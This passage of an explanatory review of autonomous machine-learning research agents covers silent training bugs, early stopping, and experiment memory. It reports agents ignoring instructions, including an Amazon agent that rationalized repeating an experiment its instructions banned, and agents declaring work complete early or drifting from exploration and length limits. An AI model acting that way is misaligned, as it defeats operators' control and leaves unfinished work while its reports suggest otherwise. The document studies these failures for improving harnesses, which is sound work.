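An agent can write the right code and still run different code. A first-person account published by the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an autoresearch session in which this happened because of a linter, a tool that checks source code for errors and poor style and can rewrite it automatically. Each time the agent saved the training script, train.py, the linter changed a learning rate called `SCALAR_LR` from 0.5 to 0.3.

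The agent committed its version of the file, but the run used the linter's version. The agent missed this because it checked the changes recorded in Git, not the file on disk when the run began. Nothing crashed, and the scores were plausible because a network also trains at a learning rate of 0.3. The author noticed only after experiments 30 to 38 had produced no improvement, and estimates that the mistake wasted about four hours of computing.

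This is a single anecdote, and parts of it are puzzling. Linters normally change a program's formatting rather than its numbers, and the author does not explain why this one behaved differently. It is also hard to see how the linter could have wasted four hours, since the whole session's 40 runs would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each, not counting start-up and the agent's work between runs. The weakness is still real, because any program that can write to the script between the commit and the run can cause the same problem, and so can an agent that edits one copy of a file and launches another.

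### Why a falling loss does not reveal these errors

Training adjusts the weights to reduce whatever number the script computes, so the loss can fall even when that number is the wrong one. With the broadcasting bug, the network gets steadily better at predicting the average. With a stray `.detach()`, the loss can keep falling because the rest of the network still learns. An actor-critic script or a script with an altered learning rate can also learn. If only the scoring is broken, the training loss may be correct.

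The keep-or-revert loop makes silent bugs more harmful because it uses every score to judge the idea behind the edit. If a bug worsens the score, the loop discards the edit and the results table records that the idea failed, although the agent never tested the idea. If the bug improves the score, the loop keeps it and builds every later experiment on it.

Comparing a score with a fixed reference point is more informative than watching its trend. In the forecasting example, an agent could compare its network with a program that always answers 200. A tie would suggest that the network is ignoring its inputs. For a network that reads single bytes, a score of 8 bits per byte means it has learned nothing, and a score of zero is impossible on real text. These comparisons catch only large errors. They would miss a learning rate of 0.3 instead of 0.5, which leaves the score well within the normal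 range.

### How often do frontier agents leave such bugs?

The closest measurement comes from ordinary software. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which a developer's change worked as intended but introduced a defect that a later change repaired. The repair typically came about three months later. In one case, the testing tool Pytest was changed to recognize Python environments by a standard marker file. The popular conda system does not create that file, so Pytest started collecting tests from installed packages that it should have ignored.

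Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the original tasks without mentioning the defects, then tested whether each solution worked and whether it avoided the defect. In 129 of the 212 cases, the defect is silent, meaning it produces a wrong result rather than an error message.

On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed only 14.8% without the defect. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of completion without the defect, at 24.5%. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed 92.0% of the tasks, but 20.8% without the defect. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to the models, the average success rate rose to 91.2%. The models were usually able to handle the problem but overlooked it while writing the code.

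Every task in the benchmark comes from a case where a human developer made a mistake and the project accepted the faulty change, so these figures do not mean that 85% of agents' edits contain a bug. They also include tasks that the agent failed for other reasons. The figures show that agents often miss traps that people missed too, and the same is probably true of training scripts.

Only partial counts exist for training code itself. The renamed weights spoiled three of Kampa and colleagues' 245 sessions, but their scoring program was bound to expose that bug. A session with a silent bug that only made the network somewhat worse would have counted as a success.

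*Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, gives some evidence that agents can spot hidden errors. Several agents reported mistakes in the code and data their operator supplied. One found that a function produced undefined gradients at a particular input and documented a fix. Another noticed that two benchmark files were identical. But the agents hadn't made these mistakes themselves, whereas Patel and colleagues tested whether agents foresee their own.

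### Checks that find silent bugs

The agent can test its change by overfitting a tiny batch of perhaps eight examples, with dropout and other random effects switched off. A working network can memorize eight examples, so the training loss should fall almost to zero. With the broadcasting bug, the loss levels off at the variance of the eight targets, and the agent learns within seconds that something is wrong.

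The test can also reveal missing gradients, unless other losses still train the affected part of the network. It does not detect a bits-per-byte formula that lacks the division by ln 2, because a loss of zero converts to zero with or without the division. It also does not reveal that actor-critic has replaced tree search. The case for the test rests on arithmetic, as neither Hogan and colleagues nor Trehan and Chopra measured how many of their agents' bugs it would have caught.

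In a known-answer test, the agent runs code on an input whose correct output it already knows. If all 256 possible bytes get the same probability, a bits-per-byte function must return 8. If the function leaves out the division by ln 2, it returns 5.55. A loss function must return zero for perfect predictions, but one with the broadcasting bug doesn't. To test saved weights, the agent can load the file into a fresh copy of the network and check that it gives the same output as the original.

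AlphaLab uses tests like these. An agent called the Tester checks the scoring code against error values worked out by hand on small sets of numbers. The agent has to know the right answer, though, and if it misunderstands the metric, it may build the same misunderstanding into the test.

*SpecGuardBench* (2026) gives an idea of how often agents write bad tests. Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6-sol, wrote programs to check whether software obeys a written specification. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Some checks were stricter than the specification and rejected correct software, while others missed violations. Most of the misses remained even when the researchers supplied test scenarios proven to expose the violation, so the fault was usually in what the check looked for. A metric that decides which edits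 to keep is safer when a person supplies the expected answers or, as in autoresearch, locks the scoring code.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. The harness can record the hash of train.py when the agent commits it, compute it again just before launch and refuse to run if the two differ. This would have stopped the altered script in the O'Reilly account before its first run. The author proposes such a check, which takes three lines of code, but had not yet tried it. A hash cannot detect mistakes that the agent wrote itself. It also misses settings that another file or a command-line option overrides, so the script should print the learning rate it is actually using.

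In AlphaLab, one agent builds the scoring code and another, the Critic, reviews it without having seen the first agent's process or reasoning. If the Critic finds a serious problem, the code goes back to the builder, and otherwise it goes to the Tester.

Hogan and colleagues report several real bugs that were caught. In an exchange-rate task, the code estimated volatility with the current day's closing price, which would not be known when the forecast was made. In the traffic task, the Critic found that the network's input could overlap with the hours it had to predict. In the task of writing fast GPU programs, the code that compared each new program's output with the correct output had its inputs swapped and would have accepted almost anything.

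The Critic missed the faulty electricity results and the mixed traffic scores. It finishes its reviews before the experiments begin, so it never sees the training scripts that agents write later. It also needs a limit on the number of reviews, because a model told to find problems will keep finding them even when only trivial ones are left. Hogan and colleagues tested AlphaLab without its playbook and without its initial data exploration, but not without the Critic, so nobody knows how much the Critic affects the final results.

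The evidence for asking an agent to review its own changes is weaker. Patel and colleagues found that popular code-review skills (ready-made instructions for examining code) did not help agents avoid the hidden defects. Prompting agents to anticipate problems raised Opus 5's success rate by 11 percentage points, but these prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Braun had good results from a separate agent told to look for other explanations of each finding, but often had to start it by hand.

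A review also depends on what the reviewer can read. Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agent caught the missing tree search, but in another project nobody noticed meaningless outputs until a person stepped in. They trace such lapses to evaluations based on the coding agent's own reports, and recommend giving the reviewer the raw logs. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Code's papers scored 0.85 points lower on a ten-point scale, and Codex's 0.42 lower, when reviewers could see the code and logs as well as the paper. Different AI reviewers scored the papers with and without the code and logs, so some of the drop may come from stricter reviewers.

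## Why do agents stop before their time or compute is used up?

In most harnesses the model decides when a session is over, and many models end it too soon. Researchers have suggested several causes, such as saving tokens or misjudging how long work takes, but have not isolated any of them. Making an agent continue sometimes improves the result a great deal, but it can also add cost without improving anything.

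Agents can stop too soon in three ways. An agent can end the session with hours left. It can abandon an idea after a test too weak to judge it. Or it can work until the deadline but settle early on one family of ideas. A harness that keeps the session running prevents the first problem, but the agent may still abandon good ideas or search too narrowly.

### Ending the session early

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. The agents had up to 12 hours per paper, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, saying either that the work was complete or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The best average score was only 21.0%, measured as the weighted share of requirements met on a checklist written with each paper's authors.

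Starace and colleagues then built a second harness that removed the option to end early and told the agent to work in small steps. They tried it with three of the models:

| Model | Score when the agent could end early | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

OpenAI's two models improved a lot, while Claude, which had seldom ended early, got worse. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better. They changed the instructions at the same time as they removed the option to stop, so the experiment can't show how much of o1's gain came from working longer.

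Tripling o1's time to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On a subset of four papers, its score mostly leveled off after the first hour. People with PhD-level training in machine learning started more slowly on the same papers but overtook it after 24 hours.

### When is stopping early just economy?

An agent may stop early because it has finished. In Kampa and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, used 50.15% of its time on average, while the other six agents typically used all of theirs. Yet GPT-5.5 had the best single result on four of the seven tasks.

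| Task | Share of time GPT-5.5 used | Rank of its average score | Rank of its best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 63% | 3 | 1 |
| Language modeling | 62% | 2 | 1 |
| Text classification | 59% | 1 | 1 |
| Graph learning | 51% | 1 | 2 |
| Tabular prediction | 44% | 1 | 1 |
| Time-series forecasting | 38% | 2 | 4 |
| Image segmentation | 34% | 4 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 often trained two to four small models at once, blended their predictions and stopped when the blend scored well. All four of its wins came from blends.

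Whether stopping makes sense depends on what another run costs and what it might gain. In a keep-or-revert loop, a failed run leaves the best script unchanged, so if the GPU time is already paid for, the main cost of continuing is tokens. The possible gain is easy to underestimate. Suppose each new edit has a 5% chance of improving the score. The next run will probably fail, but an agent with five hours left in autoresearch can make about 60 more runs, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

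$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

GPT-5.5 seems to have worked efficiently on text classification, where it had both the best average and the best single score. On language modeling, it probably stopped too soon. Only one of its five sessions produced a blend, which scored 1.973 bits per byte, the best result of any agent. The other four averaged about 2.127, worse than Claude Opus 4.7's average of 2.086. GPT-5.5 used about 25 of its 40 minutes on this task, so it usually had time left to try a blend, and the benchmark gave no credit for using fewer tokens.

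The case is weaker for image segmentation, where GPT-5.5 left 53 of 80 minutes unused and averaged below all three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won that task by averaging its network's predictions over flipped copies of each image. GPT-5.5 had time to try this, but it might not have done so even if it had kept working.

### Agents with six days and $3,000

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow evaluation", in which agents were given the central question of an unpublished research paper and that paper's authors graded the results as conference reviewers. This covers much more than editing a training script, because the agent must also design experiments, choose data and write a paper.

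Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents each worked on a project. One investigated whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other had to design a detector that warns when TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, is losing accuracy on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and separate credits for GPUs.

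The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Both could check their spending and remaining time at any moment, and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. On a six-point scale, the human reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject").

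From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures:

1. The agents judged poorly what a publishable paper requires.
2. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.
3. They did not abandon a failing approach and start again.
4. They had little sense of their time and money.
5. They gradually stopped following instructions, including limits on the paper's length.

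Agents' poor sense of time and money is most directly relevant to why they stop early. But an agent that won't start over may also stop because it sees nothing useful to do with its remaining days.

Stopping was a failure by the agents' own standard, because their AI reviewer never accepted either paper. But more work may not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues extended the original five-day deadline by a day after both agents had submitted drafts that they themselves rated "Weak Reject". The personality agent used the extra day to run a nine-hour test of a new method on three GPUs, but the test failed. Kirgis and colleagues think that even more time would have produced longer papers with the same weaknesses.

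Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

### Abandoning an idea after a weak test

The autoresearch loop can cause an agent to drop a good idea. Suppose an agent doubles the width of a network, and the wider network needs a lower learning rate. The first five-minute run scores worse, so the loop undoes the edit, which is marked "discard" in the results table. Two more runs with lower learning rates might have shown that the wider network was better. The loop allows the agent to make those runs but does not require them.

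The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluation used small experiments to reject six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then argued that no detector based on the network's internal workings could do better than simpler methods, and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen had also found that the signals the agent tested don't work, so the agent may have been right to drop them. But it was wrong to conclude that no other signals would work when it still had more than 100 hours to look for them.

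An agent can also stop a training run before it produces a result. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a set of research tasks on language models, includes a case where an agent started a run of about 10 hours. The agent knew it had about 21 hours left, but it killed the run to look for a more efficient method and ended with a worse result.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found similar impatience in agents. The researchers took five published papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent a method that beat the remaining baselines. Like the shadow evaluations, this work is broader than editing a script, although a program scores the results. The main agent, built on GPT-5, had 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the baseline on the main task in one of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks.

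In a variant of the experiment that let the agent run jobs in parallel, it launched three training jobs and found their logs empty. It assumed they had failed, canceled all three after 52 minutes, and finished with a score of zero.

Another agent in ResearchGym, Claude Code, made the opposite mistake and waited too long. The log of the training job it was watching stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. Claude Code noticed the frozen timestamp but decided that the output was probably delayed, and at 10:13 p.m. it was still waiting for the job, which had crashed. Telling an agent to be more patient would have made this worse. Both agents needed a better way to tell whether a job was making progress, such as a step counter that the script updates every minute.

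Garikaparthi and colleagues also list poor time management as a common failure. Agents started expensive runs before checking that the code was correct, or left no time for grading and controlled comparisons.

### Settling on one family of ideas

An agent can use all its time and still explore very little. One task in ResearchGym was to teach a network new categories of images without making it forget the old ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts, and every one combined small trainable additions to the network with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier categories. The agents gave their methods different names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made them look more varied than they were. The researchers think the baseline code often led agents toward one approach.

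Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the core idea of the original paper, it reached only 78.5% accuracy on this task, below the 86.8% of the baseline it had been given. The agent understood the idea but did not implement it well enough to benefit, and it ran out of time with half of the smaller tasks undone.

Kampa and colleagues saw narrow search when agents edited ordinary scripts. In one graph-learning session, Qwen 3.6+ launched 36 training scripts, all with the same basic network design. Opus 4.7 usually launched only five to eight scripts per task but tried three to seven designs. The number of runs is therefore a poor measure of how widely an agent has searched. Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score of the seven agents and Qwen the lowest, though the two averaged nearly the same on graph learning.

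Settling on a design can be the right choice, because a good design takes time to refine. Hogan and colleagues built this into AlphaLab, whose planner explores broadly while more than 20 of the 50 experiments remain and mainly refines once 10 or fewer are left. In their language-model task, Opus 4.6 settled on wider networks than GPT-5.2's best network and got the best score, 0.758 bits per byte. Hogan and colleagues attribute its lead over GPT-5.2 partly to that choice. Sonnet 4.6 came second with a recipe that neither of the others found, so each model missed something that another discovered.

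Newer models differ widely in how much they tune settings. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* gives agents 24 hours for each of 29 machine-learning tasks. A language model classified 200 rounds of work from each agent and labeled 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds as only adjusting the settings of an existing method, compared with 7.0% of Claude Fable 5.1's. The real gap may be smaller, because Fable sometimes tested several variants privately before submitting one, while Sol made many submissions, so more of its tuning was visible.

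### What might make agents stop?

Kampa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 ended its sessions early to save tokens. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the model's habit of stopping once a blend scored well. GPT-5.5 was the only model they ran in Codex, so the cause could be the model, the harness or both. In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 left more than half of its $3,000 unspent, so a generous budget doesn't remove the problem. This result doesn't rule out token saving, because an agent that had learned to save tokens might do so even when told to spend its budget.

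Training on short tasks is another possible cause. A model that has mostly practiced tasks lasting a few minutes may learn to finish as soon as something works. *InnovatorBench* makes the related argument that a time budget gives a model no direct signal for learning to use time well. Testing the effect of short tasks would require training otherwise identical models on short and long tasks, which none of these studies did. If short tasks are a cause, they do not affect all models equally, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom ended early in PaperBench while o1 often did.

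Kirgis and colleagues think agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text about human work. An agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, which no person could do. If it plans as though it worked at human speed, it finishes its plan early and sees nothing left to do. The personality agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five.

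Agents can also underestimate how long a job will take. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10 hours to improve a small language model through further training. Claude Opus 4.5 started a run that, judging by its progress bar, would have taken almost 15 hours. The run was cut off after nearly six hours.

Sometimes the agent misunderstands the limit. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) describes a case where the instructions allowed 12 hours for training, not counting the final test. The agent treated the 12 hours as a deadline for all GPU use and skipped the test, so it had a trained model but no benchmark score to report.

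Harness faults seem to explain less of the early stopping. A bug in the shadow evaluations' software forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and five in the personality project, yet Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers. Long sessions strain an agent's memory of earlier work, which may make additional hours less productive. When Garikaparthi and colleagues extended the best attempt at each ResearchGym task by 12 hours and $10, the agents spent much of the extra time on retries and the results did not improve.

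### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to stop, as autoresearch does. The studies here did not compare sessions with and without such an instruction, but the shadow evaluations suggest that instructions alone are weak. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, so they required at least 48 hours of exploration before the agent could start writing. A second agent could waive the minimum if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules at first but later ignored them.

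More reasoning may keep agents working longer. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and returned its papers within a few days. With reasoning set to extra high, it worked closer to the deadline and wrote better papers. Kirgis and colleagues had also revised the harness in between, so the added reasoning may not explain all of the change.

Removing the agent's option to stop has the best experimental support, because Starace and colleagues ran the same models with and without that option, though they also changed the instructions. A similar approach is to restart the agent whenever it stops. According to PostTrainBench's public leaderboard, a person had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

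Kirgis and colleagues automated restarts when they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, another model reviewed its paper and the harness sent it back to work with the review. This solved the problem of unused money, but the agent now spent too fast. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, at roughly $60 an hour, whereas spreading the money over six days would have meant about $21 an hour. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, began scaling up its chosen solution late, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. A harness could also reserve part of the budget for the final experiments and the write-up, though Kirgis and colleagues did not try this.

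Bespoke Labs found that an agent can score much higher if it keeps working after its first round. Their harness starts a new round whenever one ends, until the 24-hour session is over. They score agents on hidden test data, on a scale where a trivial solution typically gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. Across 22 tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.441 after its first round of 200 turns and 0.592 by the end. Muse Spark 1.3 rose only from 0.403 to 0.449.

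Much of that gain came from learning what to try. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier sessions into a one-sentence hint and gave it to fresh agents. With the hint, Opus 5 scored 0.547 in 200 turns, about 70% of the way from its first-round score to its final one. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.447, almost as much as in its full session.

A visible clock can help an agent plan. After the cutoff in PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 checked a timer, saw it had 3 hours and 57 minutes left, and reduced its training data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000. With 48 minutes left, it did one more run, which raised its score on a programming test from 28.7% to 37.3%. But the agents in the shadow evaluations checked their clocks often and still finished early. Bespoke Labs also shows agents the remaining time, but did not run the same sessions without the clock, so the effect of the clock alone is unknown.

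The harness, rather than the model, can also determine when a session ends. AlphaLab ends a session after 20 experiments in a row without an improvement, or when it has used its full allowance of experiments. The first rule can still end a session too soon. Hogan and colleagues ran a simple loop modeled on autoresearch for comparison, and GPT-5.2 found 3 improvements in 50 attempts. If every attempt had that same 6% chance, a given series of 20 would contain no improvement with probability 0.94²⁰, or about 29%, even though further attempts would be just as likely to succeed. All the AlphaLab sessions that Hogan and colleagues report reached the limit on experiments before this rule could end them.

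## How well do agents keep track of the experiments they have already run?

Agents can now store almost everything about their past experiments, yet they still repeat failed ones and draw wrong lessons from them. An agent at Amazon tried the same failed setting at least six times, although its instructions told it not to. Longer contexts and better files have improved agents' recall more than their judgment. In the most direct comparison so far, a model judged new ideas best when it saw only the few past attempts that resembled them.

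### What an agent needs to remember, and how it forgets

To learn from a run, an agent needs to know what it edited, which version of the code it edited, what the score was and why. The version is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent raises the learning rate on its tenth run and the score gets worse. By its sixtieth run it has doubled the batch size, which often calls for a higher learning rate. If the agent remembers only that raising the learning rate made the score worse, it will skip an edit that might now work.

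The reason matters because a silent bug can give a good idea a bad score. Another job that slows the GPU can do the same, because the network then trains on less text in the same five minutes.

A long session can exceed the agent's context. If each run adds 4,000 tokens of code, logs and reasoning, 100 runs add 400,000. Many harnesses then replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, and a short summary can easily lose exact settings. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents lost track of decisions and settings during long tasks, and that some baselines ran with entirely different settings from those in the plan. Trehan and Chopra responded by having Claude Code log its decisions at the end of every session.

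A restart erases whatever the agent has not saved. In *AstroMemBench* (2026), a memory benchmark for agents that operate spacecraft, an agent without a separate memory scored 62 points lower in a new session than in the session where it had received the information. Two memory systems that store information outside the context and look it up when needed raised the score after a restart by 38 and 55 points.

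Agents that work in parallel may never see each other's results. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* studied this in AIDE, an agent that explores many branches of candidate programs. When a program crashes, AIDE passes the error only to the attempt to repair that program, so other branches run into the same bug. With GPT-5-mini as the model, 46% of bug encounters were redundant. A shared list of known bugs and fixes cut this to 7.8%, and the share of sessions with a valid result rose from 81% to 100%. The new version also abandoned branches that timed out, so the list may not account for all of the increase in valid results.

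### An experiment that failed six times

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* gives the fullest account of repeated experiments in autoresearch. An Amazon team used the method for twelve weeks to improve book recommendations, running more than 220 experiments on two systems. The first system learned to place related books close together, and each run took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The second sorted books into a hierarchy of groups, and each run took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU.

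Both agents repeated failed experiments, a problem the team calls "agent memory decay". In the book-sorting system, training for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) failed at least six times because the network overfitted, or learned the training data too closely. The instructions in program.md included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test", but the agent justified repeating the experiment by arguing that the context was different.

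Six repeats in more than 150 short runs wasted little time. The other system repeated about five runs of 9 to 19 hours each, which wasted between 45 and 95 hours on several GPUs.

The team blames the agent's habit of rationalizing, as well as limited context and missing records. Limited context cannot explain the 100-epoch case if the agent's instructions included the warning. The agent's excuse had some basis, since changing the network can change how long it should train, but the repeats kept failing.

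To reduce repeated experiments, the team saved program.md in storage that outlasts each training job. For the book-sorting system, a person updated the file between sessions. The paper reports that this made repeats less frequent but did not eliminate them. The team did not run the same sessions without the file, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The shared bug list in AIDE seems to have worked better than Amazon's written ban, perhaps because they covered different kinds of lessons. A setting that a software library no longer accepts will crash every script that uses it, no matter how the network changes. But whether 100 epochs is too many depends on the network and the data, so an agent can always find a reason to try it again.

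### New wording, bundled changes and wrong lessons

A repeated idea can be hard to recognize. *Why Coding Agents Fail at ML (and How to Fix It)* (2026), a EuroPython poster by a data scientist, lists rediscovering old ideas in slightly different wording as one of the recurring failures of coding agents. For example, "use stronger regularization" and "increase weight decay" might lead to the same edit, but a search for one phrase won't find the other.

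*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes a system that detects duplicate proposals by comparing their settings instead of their wording. It divides the number of settings two proposals share by the number of distinct settings across both (their Jaccard similarity) and treats them as duplicates if the result exceeds 0.9. If each proposal has 20 settings and they differ in one, they share 19 of 21 distinct settings, for a similarity of 0.905, so the system would reject the newer proposal. This catches reworded duplicates, but it could also block a useful repeat after other parts of the code have changed.

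The poster also warns against making several changes in one run. If the current score is 1.000 bits per byte, edit A alone might improve it to 0.990 and edit B alone might worsen it to 1.006. An agent that tries both together might get 0.996, keep both, and record that both helped. In Hogan and colleagues' AlphaLab, Opus 4.6 added six techniques to one language model, and the resulting score of 0.772 can't show which of them helped. Testing every combination would take 64 runs (2⁶), so the poster's system limits each edit to one aspect of the code and combines the successful edits at the end.

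Agents can also remember a result correctly and learn the wrong lesson from it. Another of Opus 4.6's language models, with 12 layers, scored 0.762 while processing 168,000 tokens per second. Five variants with extra techniques scored worse, between 0.820 and 0.846, but they processed only 68,000 to 89,000 tokens per second, so they trained on about half as much text in their 20 minutes. The techniques may have slowed training, or other jobs may have been using the hardware. Hogan and colleagues estimate that competition for the GPUs added about 0.05 bits per byte of noise. An agent that recorded only the scores might reject techniques that would have worked on an idle machine.

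Agents can also record a lesson without saying when it applies. In traffic forecasting, Opus 4.6 tried 14 ways of correcting a trained network's forecasts or combining them with others, and concluded in its playbook that such corrections do not work. On the same task, GPT-5.2 recommended one of these corrections in its playbook because it consistently reduced the error. Both may be right, since the agents were correcting different kinds of network. But either lesson could mislead a later agent that doesn't know which kind of network it applies to.

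Some playbook entries are out of date. After 50 language-model experiments, GPT-5.2's playbook still listed 0.9786, from a 24-layer network, as the best verified score. The session's actual best was 0.9697 (lower is better), from an 8-layer network. AlphaLab's leaderboard mixes short tests with full runs, which may have hidden the better result. Agents do correct some of these errors. Opus 4.6 first recommended deep networks of about 20 layers, then reversed its advice when they scored badly.

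### Which form of record works best?

| Record | What it keeps | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The exact code of each saved edit | The score and the agent's reasons |
| Results table | The score and status of every run | The details of the edit and the cause of the result |
| Prose playbook | General lessons and explanations | The conditions under which a lesson holds |
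| Retrieval of similar attempts | The past edits closest to a new idea, with their results | Relevant attempts that the search does not match |

When the agent in autoresearch undoes an edit, Git removes that edit from the normal history, so an agent that reads the history sees only the successful edits. The code of a failed edit can usually be recovered for a while, but the agent needs the version code in the results table to find it. The EuroPython poster's system avoids this problem by giving each experiment its own copy of the files and its own log.

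Even the exact code may not reproduce a result. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent searching for the best way to pack 26 circles. It had saved only its programs, which depended on timing and did not reliably produce the same arrangement. After 17 attempts without progress, the agent began saving its best arrangement and giving it to every new worker, and it soon found a better one. The equivalent in a training session is to save the trained weights and the random seed along with the script.

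*LabBook* (2026) compares several forms of record. Its agent searched for better algorithms rather than editing a training script, but it also had to choose what to try next. The agent had lasting notes and could fetch the full code and results of earlier experiments. It scored 0.945 with both after 30 rounds on a geometry problem where higher scores are better. It scored 0.887 when it could fetch earlier experiments but had no notes, and about 0.633 with only the notes, which was no better than an agent with no memory. Prose notes seem to work best as an index to the exact records.

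A shared record can also help agents correct a failed attempt. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), several agents shared a history of 1,197 experiments, including the failures. On an image-classification task, one attempt narrowly missed the required result, and the agents used that measurement to fix the warmup, the early phase of training when the learning rate rises.

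### Did AlphaLab's playbook help?

Hogan and colleagues tested AlphaLab's playbook, its shared file of written lessons, by running one GPT-5.2 language-model session without it. That session's best score was 0.9941 bits per byte, 2.5% worse than the main session's 0.9697. They attribute the difference to workers having to rediscover lessons such as turning off torch.compile.

Hogan and colleagues' own repeat sessions undermine this conclusion. They ran the experiment phase of the full system five times with the same inputs, and the best scores were 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020, with a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The session without a playbook therefore did as well as the average session with one. The difference arose because they compared it with the second-best of the five, which scored 0.970. If the main session had been the one that scored 1.006, removing the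 playbook would have looked like an improvement.

The test does not show a benefit from the playbook, but the single session without it may have been lucky. A better test would need several sessions with the playbook and several without. Each session takes about 40 hours and costs $150 to $200 in model use. Hogan and colleagues describe their single-session comparisons as indicative rather than conclusive.

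The test also removed only part of AlphaLab's memory. Besides the playbook, the planner normally receives the leaderboard, reports on recent experiments and notes from the initial data exploration. Hogan and colleagues removed one component at a time, so the session without a playbook presumably still had the others. Skipping the initial exploration had a larger effect than removing the playbook. The best score without it was 1.0908, worse than the best score in any of the five full sessions, though this was also a single session.

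*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that any memory test include a third arm in which the agent receives the raw history. If that agent does as well as one given a playbook, past information helps, but distilling it into a playbook adds nothing. AlphaLab's test had no such arm.

Memory tests can also fail in less visible ways. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports that its system had been saving memories but never reading them, so neither side of any earlier comparison "with" and "without" memory had used it. In another comparison, the researchers fixed a bug in how the software read the model's answers, but only on the side with memory. Memory then appeared to give a gain of 37 percentage points. With the fix on both sides, the gain was one point.

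### Judging an edit before running it

*REHEARSE* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studies whether agents can use past results to tell which edits are worth testing. It starts with public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In AutoSOTA's first two rounds on a task, 70% of edits improved the score. From the sixth round on, only 43% did, and the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

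From these logs, Ji and Ding assembled 366 pairs of edits with known results. In 296 pairs, both edits started from the same version of the code, but only one improved the score. In the other 70, both edits improved the score, one more than the other. A language model read what each edit would change and why it might work, then picked the one it judged better. Models tend to favor whichever option comes first, so Ji and Ding asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted an answer only if both choices agreed. They averaged the results over three models.

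A judge with no record of earlier attempts was right 82.8% of the time early in a session, but only 56.9% of the time once the session had three or more successful edits. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The share of pairs on which the judge made a consistent choice rose from 76% to 85%. Ji and Ding call this the "confidence cliff".

They then gave the judge different forms of history for the late pairs:

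| What the judge saw | Correct when it answered | Pairs it answered |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 56.9% | 85% |
| Full history | 70.8% | 80% |
| A model's reflections on past attempts | 74.1% | 90% |
| A summary of the history | 80.9% | 78% |
| Only the most similar past attempts | 83.5% | 77% |

The 56.9% applies to a judge that Ji and Ding gave no history, so it overstates how badly an agent with a results table would do. Late edits may also be harder to predict for other reasons. The comparison between forms of history is more reliable because every version of the judge was given the same pairs. The judge did clearly better with similar attempts than with the full history, but only 2.6 points better than with a summary.

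Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing what the agent has already tried. When Ji and Ding hid whether similar past attempts had worked, the judge was still right 77.5% of the time. Adding the recorded reason for each failure lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%. Perhaps many of these reasons were guesses, and the wrong ones misled the judge.

Ji and Ding also tested the method in live sessions, for a total of 4,000 training runs. Most of the detail comes from the autoresearch task, where they compared four versions of the loop, each in five sessions of 100 runs:

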